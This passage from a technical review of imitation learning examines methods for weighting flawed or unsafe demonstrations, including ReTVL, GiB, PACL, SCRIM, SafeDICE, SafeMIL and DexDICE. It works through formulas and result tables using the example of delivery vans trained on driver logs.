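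compared with 17% without weights. The van has learned to swerve into oncoming traffic, and the tailgating that caused the emergency keeps its full weight.

Spreading the collision penalty backward over earlier steps doesn't solve the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, braking one step before the collision gets 90% of the penalty, while the decision to close the gap 20 steps earlier gets 12%. Advantage is a better measure. Closing the gap has a negative advantage because it makes a safe arrival less likely than keeping a distance would, while braking hard has a positive one even if a collision follows. These advantages are hard to estimate from logs that contain few collisions.

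In a later method, CCHAL, Islam tries to assign credit to single decisions. CCHAL spreads each trajectory's quality score over its decisions, so that similar decisions in similar states get similar credit. It also gives more weight to states where people acted differently in successful and failed cases. He reports that CCHAL outperformed the methods he compared it with, including HALIDE, on three of four datasets. Comparing successful and failed cases can't reveal a violation that both groups share, such as tailgating by every driver.

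Corrections can also show where something went wrong. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use them in a method called ReTVL. People mark the moment when a robot's operator starts to correct a mistake, such as a poor grip on a block. ReTVL then trains a value function $V$, an estimate of progress on the task, to be lower at that moment than shortly before or after it. If $h^+$ is the moment that should have the higher value and $h^-$ the other one, the loss is

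$$-u\,\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{V(h^+)-V(h^-)}{k}\right),$$

where $k$ is a scaling constant and $u$ shrinks as $h^+$ gets further from the mark. Away from corrections, the target value at step $t$ of a successful recording with $T$ steps is simply $t/T$.

The policy learns from short chunks of actions. If $r_t$ is the rise in value over a chunk, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these rises across the data, the chunk's weight is

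$$w_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_t-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right).$$

Clipping sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A chunk over which the value rises by the average amount gets a weight of 0.5. A mistake that lowers the value gets a smaller weight, and the correction that follows gets a larger one.

Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL on four tasks with a real robot arm, using 30 annotated recordings per task to train the value function. Policies trained with ReTVL's weights succeeded in 80% of trials on average, compared with 41% for unweighted cloning and 63% for policies trained with weights from a value function that learned only from progress. Each result covers 20 trials per task. The tests measured only success rate, so they don't show whether the robot collided with things less often or used less force.

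In recordings with corrections, mistaken chunks had an average weight of 0.11 with ReTVL and 0.54 with the progress-based values. An average chunk gets about 0.5 under Qin and colleagues' formula, and they divide the loss by the sum of the weights, so the progress-based method hardly reduced the influence of these mistakes relative to the other chunks. Qin and colleagues describe 0.54 as a reduction because they compare it with the weight of 1 in unweighted cloning. The progress-based method's higher success rate probably came from other changes in the weights, perhaps in recordings of failed attempts.

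ReTVL depends on the demonstrator noticing the mistake. A van driver who runs a red light on purpose makes no correction, so there is nothing to mark, and the value function treats the trip as ordinary progress. Waiting at the light produces no visible progress. If $\mu=\sigma$, a chunk of driving through at twice the average rate of progress gets a weight of 0.75, three times the 0.25 given to a chunk of waiting.

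### For and against keeping flawed demonstrations

Careful drivers rarely drift toward the edge of the road, so their trips contain few examples of how to get back. A van trained only on those trips will still drift occasionally, and compounding error can then carry it further off course. Drivers who drift more often provide more examples of recovery, so removing all their trips could make the van less safe.

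The opposing argument is that each of these recoveries follows a mistake, so a policy that copies the whole trip may learn to drift as well as to recover. If it makes $m$ mistakes per trip and recovers from a share $q$ of them, the expected number of unrecovered mistakes is $m(1-q)$. The following figures are invented.

| Training data | Mistakes per trip, $m$ | Share recovered, $q$ | Unrecovered mistakes per trip |
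|---|---|---|---|
| Careful trips only | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| All trips, equal weights | 6 | 95% | 0.3 |
| Careful trips plus recoveries without the mistakes | 2 | 95% | 0.1 |

Keeping the flawed trips, including their mistakes, is safer here. But if including them raised the number of mistakes to 30 per trip, the van would have 1.5 unrecovered mistakes and would do better with careful trips only. Producing the third row requires separate weights for steps or segments, because a low weight on a whole trip reduces the influence of the mistake and the recovery equally.

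Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, weight segments. Their method first trains a network that represents each recording as a series of feature vectors and identifies recordings that differ from the majority. It then splits every recording into subtasks, such as picking up a cup or closing a drawer. For subtask $j$, it uses the good recordings to calculate the mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$ of the feature vectors. The distance of a vector $z$ from good behavior is

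$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_j)^\top\Sigma_j^{-1}(z-\mu_j)}.$$

GiB averages this distance over each subtask and discards a fixed number of subtasks with the highest averages. Like RIL-Co, it assumes that most demonstrations are good.

In the main robot experiment, an arm picked up a piece of broccoli, put it in a drawer and closed the drawer. Two of the researchers recorded the demonstrations themselves, 40 good and 20 with deliberate errors, because having inexperienced people make mistakes with a real robot would have been risky. In the table of success rates, BED is the part of the method that discards whole demonstrations.

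| Training data | Pick up | Place in drawer | Close drawer | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations only | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| All demonstrations | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Filtered by BED | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Filtered by GiB | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The first two rows support the argument against flawed data, since including it lowered success on every subtask. The last row supports keeping the good parts of flawed recordings. But BED also did much better than training on exactly the good demonstrations, although both methods remove whole recordings. BED may have kept some flawed recordings that helped, or results may vary widely between training runs. GiB's advantage over BED was small in simulation, where average success across four tasks was 0.73 with GiB and 0.71 with BED.

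The GiB results don't settle the question of recoveries, because much of the benefit could come from ordinary subtasks in flawed recordings. GiB can even count a recovery as an error because recoveries are rare. In one coffee-making demonstration, the distance peaked when the robot nudged a fallen coffee pod upright, then decreased over the next 200 steps. Sojib and colleagues suggest using such decreases to detect recoveries in future work. Their current rules for splitting recordings can also fail when someone repeats a step. They give the risk of unsafe policies as a reason for the method but measured only task success.

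### Failures as examples of what to avoid

A policy can also learn from failures without copying them. Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called PACL in *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation*. They first train a policy on human demonstrations, then let the robot attempt the task by itself. A second network, the critic, learns from the success or failure of these attempts to estimate the value of a chunk of actions. PACL labels the highest-valued 40% of the robot's chunks "good" and the lowest-valued 40% "bad", and leaves the rest unlabeled.

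The policy trains on all the chunks with their labels. When the robot is in use, the policy generates 12 chunks under the label "good", and the critic selects the one with the highest value. The policy therefore still learns the bad behavior, but under a label that the robot doesn't use.

On Square, a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, the original policy succeeded in 78.8% of trials. Training on 500 more attempts by the robot raised this to 93.2% with PACL and 80.8% with cloning all the attempts without labels. In a smaller test, PACL reached only 77.6% with 100 successful attempts and no failures, but adding 50 failed attempts raised this to 88.0%. The failures gave the critic something to compare the successes with, so this test is evidence for learning from failures but not for copying recoveries.

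Ren and colleagues also compared labeling whole attempts with labeling chunks, without the critic's final selection. Labeling each attempt by its outcome gave 88.0% success on Square, and labeling each chunk by its value gave 91.2%. With about 250 trials per method, as in the main experiment, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The chunk labels may mark the wrong actions as bad. On Square, a chunk's value correlated with the value of the robot's current state at 0.994 in successful attempts and 0.955 in failed ones, so the labels depend mostly on the situation and much less on what the robot did. In the tailgating example, hard braking would probably be labeled "bad" because that situation usually ends in a collision. Subtracting the state's value would correct for this. Ren and colleagues tried it and got a success rate of 88.8%, but their trials measured task completion,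 not damage.

PACL would cause two problems for the vans. It labels every human demonstration "good", including any by reckless drivers. It also counts any attempt that completes the task in time as a success, regardless of what the robot hits on the way.

### Weighting by the consequences of an error

The weight can also reflect how accurately the policy needs to copy a step, instead of how good the demonstrator was. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, call this the criticality of a state. If $\bar Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of how likely the task is to fail after action $a$, and $a_E$ is the demonstrated action, the criticality is

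$$C(s)=\max_{\delta}\;\bar Q(s,a_E+\delta)-\bar Q(s,a_E),$$

where $\delta$ is any change to the action within a small limit. Criticality is high when a robot is about to grip the handle of a hammer, for example, and low while its arm moves through empty space. To estimate it, their method, SCRIM, trains a second policy to make the robot fail by slightly disturbing its actions.

Weighting by criticality raised average success on four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%. On a real robot, with 25 trials per task, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging up a roll of tape. These experiments, too, counted only task success. A weight that depends only on the state cancels in the exact solution, so the improvement must come from networks that don't copy every state equally well. The weights brought no improvement on a peg-insertion task, where the original policy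 was already accurate in critical states.

SCRIM could help with safety if $\bar Q$ estimated the risk of harm instead of task failure. It would make the van copy its drivers most accurately where a small steering error could injure someone. But training requires provoking failures, which took 50 and 150 attempts on the two real-robot tasks. For the vans, this would have to be done in simulation. And if the logged drivers run a red light at a critical junction, the extra weight makes the van copy that more accurately too. Ciftci and colleagues also note that the method can't supply recoveries missing from the data.

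The average criticality of a whole demonstration can reveal successes that nearly failed. In one cube-stacking recording with a high average, the upper cube barely balances on the edge of the lower one. A label based on the outcome would not distinguish this recording from any other success. Ciftci and colleagues suggest grading demonstrations by this average, with a high value indicating a fragile one. But their training weights also increase with criticality, so the precarious stack would tend to have more influence on training than a stable one.

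## Weights learned from examples of unsafe behavior

Grades, returns and rankings can all give a high weight to a skilled driver who runs red lights, because none of them has to measure danger. A fleet can also start with examples of unsafe driving. Complaints, traffic fines and crash investigations point to particular trips, even if nobody has checked the thousands of others. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), train a policy on this kind of data, using a small set of unsafe demonstrations and a large unlabeled mix of safe and unsafe ones. They note that people often collect unsafe examples anyway, such as black-box recordings from vehicles that had accidents.

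One way to use the examples is to train the van to behave as differently from them as possible. Jang and colleagues considered adding a term that maximizes the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the policy's occupancy measure and the unsafe one. But the KL divergence has no upper limit, so this term can overwhelm the rest of the objective and make training unstable. They also adapted DExperts, a technique for language models, to imitate the unlabeled demonstrations while making actions from the unsafe demonstrations less likely. On a simulated walking robot, this method had an average cost of 173, compared with 152 for plain behavioral cloning. *UNIQ* (2024) also aims to maximize the distance from the undesired policy. SafeDICE instead subtracts the unsafe behavior from the unlabeled data and imitates what remains.

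### Subtracting the unsafe trips

Let $d_N$ be the normalized occupancy measure of the unsafe drivers, $d_P$ that of the safe drivers, and $d_U$ the distribution of steps in the unlabeled logs. If $\alpha$ is the share of unlabeled steps that come from unsafe drivers (not from optimal ones, as in the formulas of Wu and colleagues), then

$$d_U=\alpha\,d_N+(1-\alpha)\,d_P.$$

The unlabeled logs provide samples from $d_U$, and the unsafe examples provide samples from $d_N$. Solving for $d_P$ and dividing by $d_U$ gives the safe-to-unlabeled ratio:

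$$\frac{d_P(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}=\frac{d_U(s,a)-\alpha\,d_N(s,a)}{(1-\alpha)\,d_U(s,a)}.$$

Weighting each unlabeled step by this ratio turns the unlabeled logs into the safe drivers' logs, even though nobody has labeled any trip as safe.

Suppose accelerating toward a yellow light makes up 40% of the unsafe drivers' steps and 25% of the unlabeled steps, so $d_N=0.4$ and $d_U=0.25$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the safe drivers' share is $(0.25-0.2)/0.5=0.1$, and its ratio to the unlabeled share is $0.1/0.25=0.4$. With $\alpha=0.7$, the safe drivers' share comes out as $(0.25-0.28)/0.3=-0.1$, which is impossible. The ratio is then $-0.4$, so the method can't take the logarithm it needs later.

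As usual, a discriminator estimates the ratio. Jang and colleagues train a classifier $c$ to output 1 on the unsafe examples and 0 on the unlabeled steps. Its ideal output is $c^*=d_N/(d_U+d_N)$, so $d_N/d_U=c^*/(1-c^*)$. Substituting this into the ratio gives

$$\frac{d_P}{d_U}=\frac{1-(1+\alpha)\,c^*}{(1-\alpha)(1-c^*)}.$$

For the yellow light, $c^*=0.4/0.65=0.615$, and the formula again gives 0.4 when $\alpha=0.5$.

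The next table adds three more kinds of step. The true unsafe share is 0.5, and the last three columns show the weights for three assumed values of $\alpha$.

| Kind of step | Unsafe examples, $d_N$ | Unlabeled logs, $d_U$ | Weight, $\alpha=0.3$ | Weight, $\alpha=0.5$ | Weight, $\alpha=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| Wrong turn | 0 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
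| Accelerating at a yellow light | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Running a red light | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0 | −1.33 |

With the correct $\alpha$, running a red light gets a weight of exactly 0, however much time it saves. But wrong turns get the highest weight, because in this example only safe drivers make them. Weighting raises their share from 5% to 10%. A confidence score based on skill would have removed the wrong turns and might have kept the red-light running. The learned weight measures only safety, not skill. Jang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the unlabeled demonstrations already perform the task well.

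SafeDICE doesn't use the ratio as a weight directly. It looks for the occupancy measure closest to the estimated $d_P$ among those that some policy could really produce. In such a measure, visits to each state have to match the arrivals from other states plus the trips that start there. The resulting weight is

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_P(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}\;\exp\!\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)-1\big),$$

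where $s'$ is the next state and $\nu$ is a learned number for each state, which training adjusts until the visits balance. The policy then comes from weighted behavioral cloning on the unlabeled logs.

If the ratios are exact, the exponential factor equals 1 everywhere, because the safe drivers' occupancy measure already balances. The correction matters when the estimated ratios are inconsistent. For example, weighting by them alone might keep the turn toward the pedestrian zone but drop the drive through it. Because visits must balance, the method can't keep all the turns and drop everything that follows them. On the walking robot, removing the balance condition made SafeDICE's results worse.

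### Estimating the unsafe share

Nobody knows $\alpha$ for a real fleet, but the impossible result at 0.7 contains a clue. No step can have a negative share, so $\alpha$ can't exceed $d_U/d_N$ for any step. Jang and colleagues choose the largest value that satisfies this condition everywhere:

$$\hat\alpha=\min_{(s,a)}\frac{d_U(s,a)}{d_N(s,a)}.$$

In the table, the ratio is 1.3 for ordinary driving, 0.625 for yellow lights and 0.5 for red lights, so the rule correctly finds $\hat\alpha=0.5$. It succeeds because the safe drivers never run red lights. More generally, if $m$ is the smallest value of $d_P/d_N$ over all steps, the rule gives

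$$\hat\alpha=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m.$$

The estimate is therefore never too low if the distributions are known exactly. Without the red lights, the yellow lights would be the clearest sign of an unsafe driver, with $m=0.1/0.4=0.25$. The rule would give 0.625, and the van would err on the side of caution by never accelerating at a yellow light, although safe drivers sometimes do.

Jang and colleagues also prove that the estimated safe distribution is close to the true one when $m$ is small. A sign error in their proof makes the printed upper bound, $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ for any $\epsilon\ge m$, slightly too small. With the sign corrected, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is at most $m$. The rule therefore still works well if some behavior is common among unsafe drivers and almost absent among safe ones.

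In practice, the rule relies on a trained classifier and takes the minimum of $1/c-1$ over the unlabeled steps. That minimum depends only on the step the classifier rates most unsafe, so one overconfident score can remove most of the screening. If the classifier wrongly gives one step a score of 0.9, $\hat\alpha$ falls to 0.11, and running red lights still makes up 4.4% of the weighted data, compared with 5% before weighting. On the walking robot, the rule still gave better results than nine fixed values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.8, so the classifier was evidently good enough there.

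### Two other weights from the same data

Jang and colleagues compared SafeDICE with two older methods that they adapted to unsafe examples. The first is DWBC. They trained its discriminator $d$ with the unsafe trips as the reference set in place of the trusted ones, and gave each unlabeled step the weight $1-d$. The ideal output is now $\eta\,d_N/d_U$, where $\eta$ is the engineer's guess at the unsafe share, so the weight is

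$$1-d^*(s,a)=\frac{d_U(s,a)-\eta\,d_N(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}.$$

If the guess is right, DWBC's weight is SafeDICE's ratio multiplied by $1-\alpha$. A constant factor does not affect weighted cloning, so in the ideal case the two methods learn from the same weighted data. In the example, DWBC would give yellow lights a weight of 0.2 and wrong turns a weight of 1, while SafeDICE gives them 0.4 and 2. In practice, the methods differ in the balance condition and in the source of the unsafe share.

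On the walking robot, DWBC's results varied widely with that share, $\eta$, and some values produced abnormal behavior. An engineer can choose the best $\eta$ by testing several policies, but for the vans that would mean running the bad policies in traffic.

The other method turns the unsafe examples into a ranking. It adapts T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked trajectories, by assuming that every unlabeled trip $\tau_U$ is better than every labeled unsafe trip $\tau_N$. If $R(\tau)$ is the sum of a learned reward $R(s,a)$ over a trip, the loss for one pair is

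$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(R(\tau_U)-R(\tau_N)\big),$$

and $R(s,a)$ then serves as the step's weight in behavioral cloning. Jang and colleagues call the method PPL, and later work calls it T-REX-WBC.

The assumption is plainly false for the unsafe trips in the unlabeled set. Jang and colleagues object that the method will therefore prefer some unsafe behavior. A simple case shows when this happens. Suppose there are only two kinds of trip, and safe trips score $\Delta$ higher than unsafe ones. A share $\alpha$ of the comparisons then pairs two unsafe trips, and the expected loss is

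$$(1-\alpha)\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)+\alpha\log 2.$$

The second term is constant, so training increases $\Delta$ whatever the value of $\alpha$. The false comparisons weaken the signal but don't reverse it. The objection becomes serious if the network can recognize individual trips, because it can then memorize the few labeled unsafe and score all the others highly, including equally dangerous ones.

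A second weakness is that the loss depends only on differences in reward. If all trips have the same length, adding 10 to the reward of every step leaves the loss unchanged, but it changes how the rewards work as weights. Rewards of 1 and 0.1 differ by a factor of ten, but after adding 10 they become 11 and 10.1, which are nearly equal. So the training doesn't determine how strongly the weights screen out unsafe behavior unless something else fixes the level of the rewards.

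### SafeDICE in experiments

Jang and colleagues used five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two or four legs, and Safety Gym's Goal and Button tasks. For each task, they trained one policy to keep its cost low and another without regard to cost. The two policies together supplied 2,000 or 5,000 unlabeled demonstrations, and the second, unsafe policy supplied another 10 to 80 labeled ones. On four of the five tasks, the two policies had almost the same return, so a weight based on return could hardly have distinguished their demonstrations. For example, the two policies for walking on two legs had average returns of 939.7 and 940.1, but average costs of 56 and 378.

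The table shows average costs over five training runs. The last column is calculated from the others and shows how far SafeDICE reduced the cost from the level of plain cloning toward that of the safe demonstrations.

| Task | Safe demonstrations | Cloning | DWBC | Ranking weight | SafeDICE | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72.0 | 184.4 | 190.0 | 229.8 | 154.9 | 26% |
| Walker | 56.1 | 152.3 | 105.6 | 128.5 | 68.9 | 87% |
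| Quadruped | 97.0 | 178.1 | 167.2 | 169.9 | 148.2 | 37% |
| Goal | 13.8 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 39.5 | 32% |
| Button | 12.1 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 32% |

SafeDICE had the lowest cost of the imitation methods on every task, even though DWBC used the best of eight values of $\eta$ for each task. On Walker, almost none of SafeDICE's runs violated the constraint, compared with 22% for cloning. On the other four tasks, SafeDICE closed only a quarter to just over a third of the gap, and 21 to 34% of its runs still violated the constraint.

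SafeDICE didn't improve the worst runs on Cartpole. The average cost of the worst tenth was 404, compared with 393 for plain cloning. Jang and colleagues explain that the cart sometimes starts where a violation is unavoidable. This can't be the whole reason, because COptiDICE, a constrained reinforcement learning method that they gave the true rewards and costs, averaged only 184 in its worst tenth.

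On Button, SafeDICE's safer behavior came with a lower normalized return than cloning's (71 versus 89). Jang and colleagues consider the lower return desirable because the safe demonstrators, whom SafeDICE is meant to imitate, earned much less than the unsafe ones (8.3 versus 21.9).

On Walker, SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as the number of unsafe examples fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. It also did best when the unlabeled set contained four times as many unsafe demonstrations as safe ones, and when it contained four times as many safe ones as unsafe.

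In all these tests, the unlabeled data come from exactly two policies, one safe and one unsafe, and the labeled examples come from the same unsafe policy. This favors SafeDICE because its mixture formula assumes the same setup. Real drivers vary more, with some running red lights often, some rarely and some only when late. When Burnwal and colleagues tested their later method, OSIL, on unlabeled data with a range of costs, SafeDICE did about as well as unweighted cloning on most tasks.

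### SafeMIL's bags of trips

SafeMIL, the earlier method by Burnwal and colleagues, starts from the same two datasets but compares groups of trips. It borrows from multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items, called bags, and nobody knows the labels of the single items. Here, a bag contains $K$ trips drawn at random, with repeats allowed. A bag from the labeled set contains only unsafe trips. If a share $p=1-\alpha$ of the unlabeled trips is safe, a bag from the unlabeled set contains at least one safe trip with probability

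$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

The formula holds because a bag contains no safe trip only when all $K$ draws are unsafe, and each draw is unsafe with probability $1-p$. If one unlabeled trip in ten is safe, the probability of drawing at least one safe trip is 10% for a single trip, 57% for a bag of 8, and more than 99.999% for a bag of 128, the size Burnwal and colleagues used.

A network gives every step an estimated cost $\hat c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average discounted cost of its trips:

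$$S(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Training compares a bag $B_N$ of unsafe trips with a bag $B_U$ of unlabeled ones and minimizes

$$-\log\frac{e^{S(B_N)}}{e^{S(B_N)}+e^{S(B_U)}}=-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(S(B_N)-S(B_U)\big).$$

The loss falls as the unsafe bag's score rises above the unlabeled bag's. When $K=1$, it is the earlier ranking loss with costs in place of rewards. Larger bags are meant to make the comparison more reliable. A single unlabeled trip may well be as dangerous as the labeled one, but the average over 128 unlabeled trips is more likely to be lower.

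Burnwal and colleagues state that the unsafe bag has the higher true cost with the same probability, $1-(1-p)^K$, if all unsafe trips have similar costs. If their costs vary, the probability can be lower. Suppose that unsafe trips have an average cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, that safe trips cost nothing, and that only 2% of the unlabeled trips are safe. A bag of 128 unlabeled trips contains at least one safe trip 92% of the time. But one safe trip lowers the bag's average by less than 0.1, which variation among the unsafe trips can easily outweigh. By a normal approximation, the unsafe bag has the higher average only 69% of the time. Large bags therefore help mainly by averaging out chance differences, and they help less when safe trips are rare.

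The bags also let SafeMIL train on segments of 5 or 10 steps instead of whole trips, which saves computation. A short segment of an unsafe trip may show ordinary driving, so some of the labels are wrong. But unsafe trips still contain more dangerous segments on average, and the loss compares averages.

Once the cost network is trained, SafeMIL adds up the discounted cost estimates for each unlabeled trip to get $\hat C(\tau)$, which it uses in the earlier trajectory weight $e^{-\hat C(\tau)/\beta}$. The exponential avoids the problem with the level of the ranking weight because, for trips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's cost multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which doesn't affect the policy. The relative weights depend only on differences in cost, and the loss trains those differences.

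Burnwal and colleagues varied bag size on two tasks. On Swimmer, larger bags lowered the cost until the effect leveled off. On Point Goal, size made little difference, and bags of 1 and 8 trips did slightly better than some larger ones.

### Five methods on six tasks

The main test used the six DSRL tasks from the earlier comparisons, three with speed limits and three involving navigation. For each task, Burnwal and colleagues selected 50 trajectories labeled unsafe and 200 unlabeled ones, some safe and some unsafe, and removed all rewards and costs. They trained every method with five random seeds. The table shows each method's average cost minus the cost of a COptiDICE policy that had the true labels, with 95% confidence intervals. Lower values are safer, and 0 means the same cost as the COptiDICE policy.

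| Task | Cloning | DWBC | T-REX-WBC | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d Velocity | 14.72 ± 4.35 | 18.91 ± 9.94 | 9.28 ± 6.57 | 6.91 ± 4.85 | 1.19 ± 1.43 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 89.79 ± 27.12 | 118.39 ± 31.64 | 60.43 ± 8.95 | 142.58 ± 38.67 | 10.16 ± 3.05 |
| Ant Velocity | 38.51 ± 6.29 | 44.61 ± 5.99 | 25.68 ± 9.53 | 40.96 ± 8.35 | 0.86 ± 0.71 |
| Point Circle | 83.38 ± 8.84 | 84.69 ± 7.83 | 4.83 ± 1.24 | 65.36 ± 7.72 | 39.18 ± 6.42 |
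| Point Goal | 10.33 ± 1.76 | 15.08 ± 2.55 | 10.97 ± 3.64 | 11.08 ± 1.96 | 5.61 ± 1.75 |
| Point Button | −10.69 ± 10.81 | −15.41 ± 6.41 | −15.14 ± 1.52 | −11.07 ± 5.01 | −10.26 ± 2.50 |

SafeMIL nearly matched the reference policy on Walker2d and Ant. On Ant, its excess cost was 0.86, compared with 25.68 for the best of the other methods, and its return was only about 5% lower than plain cloning's. It also had the lowest cost on Swimmer and Point Goal. On Point Circle, however, the ranking weight had an excess cost of 4.83, compared with 39.18 for SafeMIL, and its return was slightly lower (0.88 of the reference policy's, versus 0.94 for SafeMIL). On Point Button, SafeMIL had the highest average cost of the five methods, although only the ranking weight's interval was entirely below SafeMIL's.

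DWBC had a higher average cost than unweighted cloning on five of the six tasks. The intervals overlap on four of those, so only the Point Goal result is clearly worse. Still, DWBC was on the whole no safer than cloning, even though only DWBC was given examples of unsafe behavior (50 of them). SafeDICE was clearly better than cloning only on Point Circle, a much weaker result than in its own paper.

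Some of the difference may come from the setup, because Burnwal and colleagues had to adapt the baselines. They fixed DWBC's $\eta$ at 0.5 for all tasks, whereas Jang and colleagues had tuned it for each one. They also trained SafeDICE with a learning rate 30 times lower and a discriminator smoothness penalty 100 times larger than in the original experiments. Since $\hat\alpha$ depends on the discriminator's most extreme output, a penalty that flattens the output could change all of SafeDICE's weights. SafeMIL, by contrast, used segments of 5 steps for the velocity tasks and 10 for the others, which suggests some tuning. The data were also harder for SafeDICE, because DSRL's trajectories come from many policies instead of two.

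The paper's headline figure, a median performance 3.7 times better than the best baseline, also needs care because it comes from ratios of excess costs, which depend heavily on the reference policy. If the reference had a true cost of 10 on Ant, the true costs would be 10.86 for SafeMIL and 35.68 for the best baseline, a ratio of 3.3 instead of 30. On Point Button, every value in the table is negative, so a ratio means little. An excess cost near 0 also doesn't prove that a policy is safe, because the reference may be over the budget. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, COptiDICE had a higher cost on Button than plain cloning, even though it used the true labels.

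Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting single steps by $1-\hat c(s,a)$ instead of weighting whole trajectories. On Swimmer and Point Goal, the only tasks where they compared the two versions, costs and returns were similar. Step weights were marginally better on Swimmer, and trajectory weights on Point Goal. The violation on Swimmer is moving too fast, which may go on for much of a trajectory, so a single weight for the whole trajectory may work almost as well as step weights. Point Circle would have been a more informative test, because the ranking method that did so well there uses step weights, which may partly explain its lead.

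### What the unsafe examples have to cover

All these methods remove whatever is more common in the unsafe examples than in the unlabeled logs. If the examples leave out a kind of violation, that violation looks safe. Suppose half the unlabeled driving is safe, a quarter consists of running red lights and a quarter of cutting through pedestrian zones. The labeled examples, which come mostly from traffic cameras, are 90% red lights and 10% pedestrian zones. If these behaviors share no steps, SafeDICE's rule gives $\hat\alpha=0.25/0.9=0.28$, and the estimated safe distribution is

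$$\frac{d_U-0.28\,d_N}{0.72}=69\%\text{ safe driving}+31\%\text{ pedestrian zones}.$$

The red lights disappear, but driving through pedestrian zones becomes more common than in the original logs.

Jang and colleagues tested such a mismatch in a small grid world, where unsafe demonstrators took two different routes, and the proportions of the two routes differed between the labeled and unlabeled sets. They report that SafeDICE avoided both routes completely, but the calculation shows that this result can't hold for every such mismatch.

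Examples of unsafe behavior can also include safe actions. Accident recordings, which Jang and colleagues suggest as a natural source, often end with hard braking, as in the tailgating example. Suppose hard braking makes up 2% of the steps in the accident recordings but only 0.5% of the unlabeled ones, with everything else roughly as in the table of driving steps. Hard braking then has the lowest ratio of $d_U$ to $d_N$, 0.25, so the rule sets $\hat\alpha$ to 0.25 and the weight of hard braking falls to 0. Running red lights keeps a weight of about 0.67, and its share of the data falls only from 5% to 3.3%. The van would learn not to brake in an emergency and would still run most of the red lights. The fleet's operator could prevent this by cutting each recording off before the emergency, or by choosing recordings because they show a violation, not because they show a crash.

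Differences in skill can confound the methods in the same way. If the unsafe examples come from drivers who were also lost or slow, the weights may penalize being lost or slow rather than driving unsafely. In their OSIL experiments, Burnwal and colleagues found that none of the methods learned a safe policy when the unsafe examples also had low rewards.

A method given only examples of unsafe behavior accepts anything unfamiliar by default, whereas one given only examples of safe behavior can reject it. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) applies this in a method of the same name, which uses two labeled sets of demonstrations, one fast but possibly unsafe and the other safe but possibly slow. The method is trained to imitate the fast demonstrations as closely as possible while keeping to the kinds of steps that the safe demonstrators take. This separates skill from safety, which a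 weight learned only from unsafe examples can't do.

DexDICE also avoids estimating $\alpha$, which Seo and colleagues describe as notoriously hard to identify. They estimate how much more common each step is among the safe demonstrations than among the unlabeled ones. The ranking of steps by this estimate doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so they need only choose a cutoff. They set it so that less than 1% of the steps in the safe demonstrations fall below it. With ten demonstrations of each kind, DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of 38 DSRL tasks, compared with 5 for plain cloning of the fast demonstrations. This suggests that a few safe examples can be worth collecting.

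In a test with a real wheeled robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle. It took 17 seconds on average, compared with 36 for a policy cloned from the safe demonstrations alone. Seo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal version of their policy has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. The trained policy has no such guarantee, because it comes from weighted cloning with a Gaussian distribution over actions, which gives every action some probability, including the forbidden ones. Moving each proposed action back into the accepted set before the robot carries it out reduces the problem, but in some states that set may be empty.

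## A separate cost model instead of a weight

In the example of one hundred drives, weighting by return gave an average return of 12.2 but 1.7 red lights run per drive. A score that counted only safety gave an average return of 9.1 with no red lights run. An engineer who knows each drive's return and cost can improve on the safety-only result by dropping the reckless drives because of their cost and weighting the rest by $e^{R/4}$. Careful drives then make up 96% of the weighted data, and the average return rises to 9.8, still with no red lights run.

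Real logs usually record neither reward nor cost. OSIL, a method by Burnwal and colleagues, learns the cost from examples of unsafe behavior and assumes that every logged trip earns a high return. Constraint inference instead assumes that the reward is known and infers the safety rule from what good drivers avoid.

### OSIL's cost model

OSIL needs a small set of labeled unsafe trips and a large set of unlabeled trips with any level of cost. It uses its cost estimates to penalize the policy's own actions, whereas SafeMIL turns its estimates back into weights.

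An encoder turns each step into a vector $z$, and a linear layer maps $z$ to a cost $\tilde c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. Two losses train both parts together on short segments of trips, five steps long in the main experiments. The pairwise loss is the one from SafeMIL, with bags of size one. It falls as the total cost of a segment from a labeled unsafe trip rises above the total cost of a segment from an unlabeled trip.

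The contrastive loss trains only the encoder. For a step $t$ in segment $\tau$, it is

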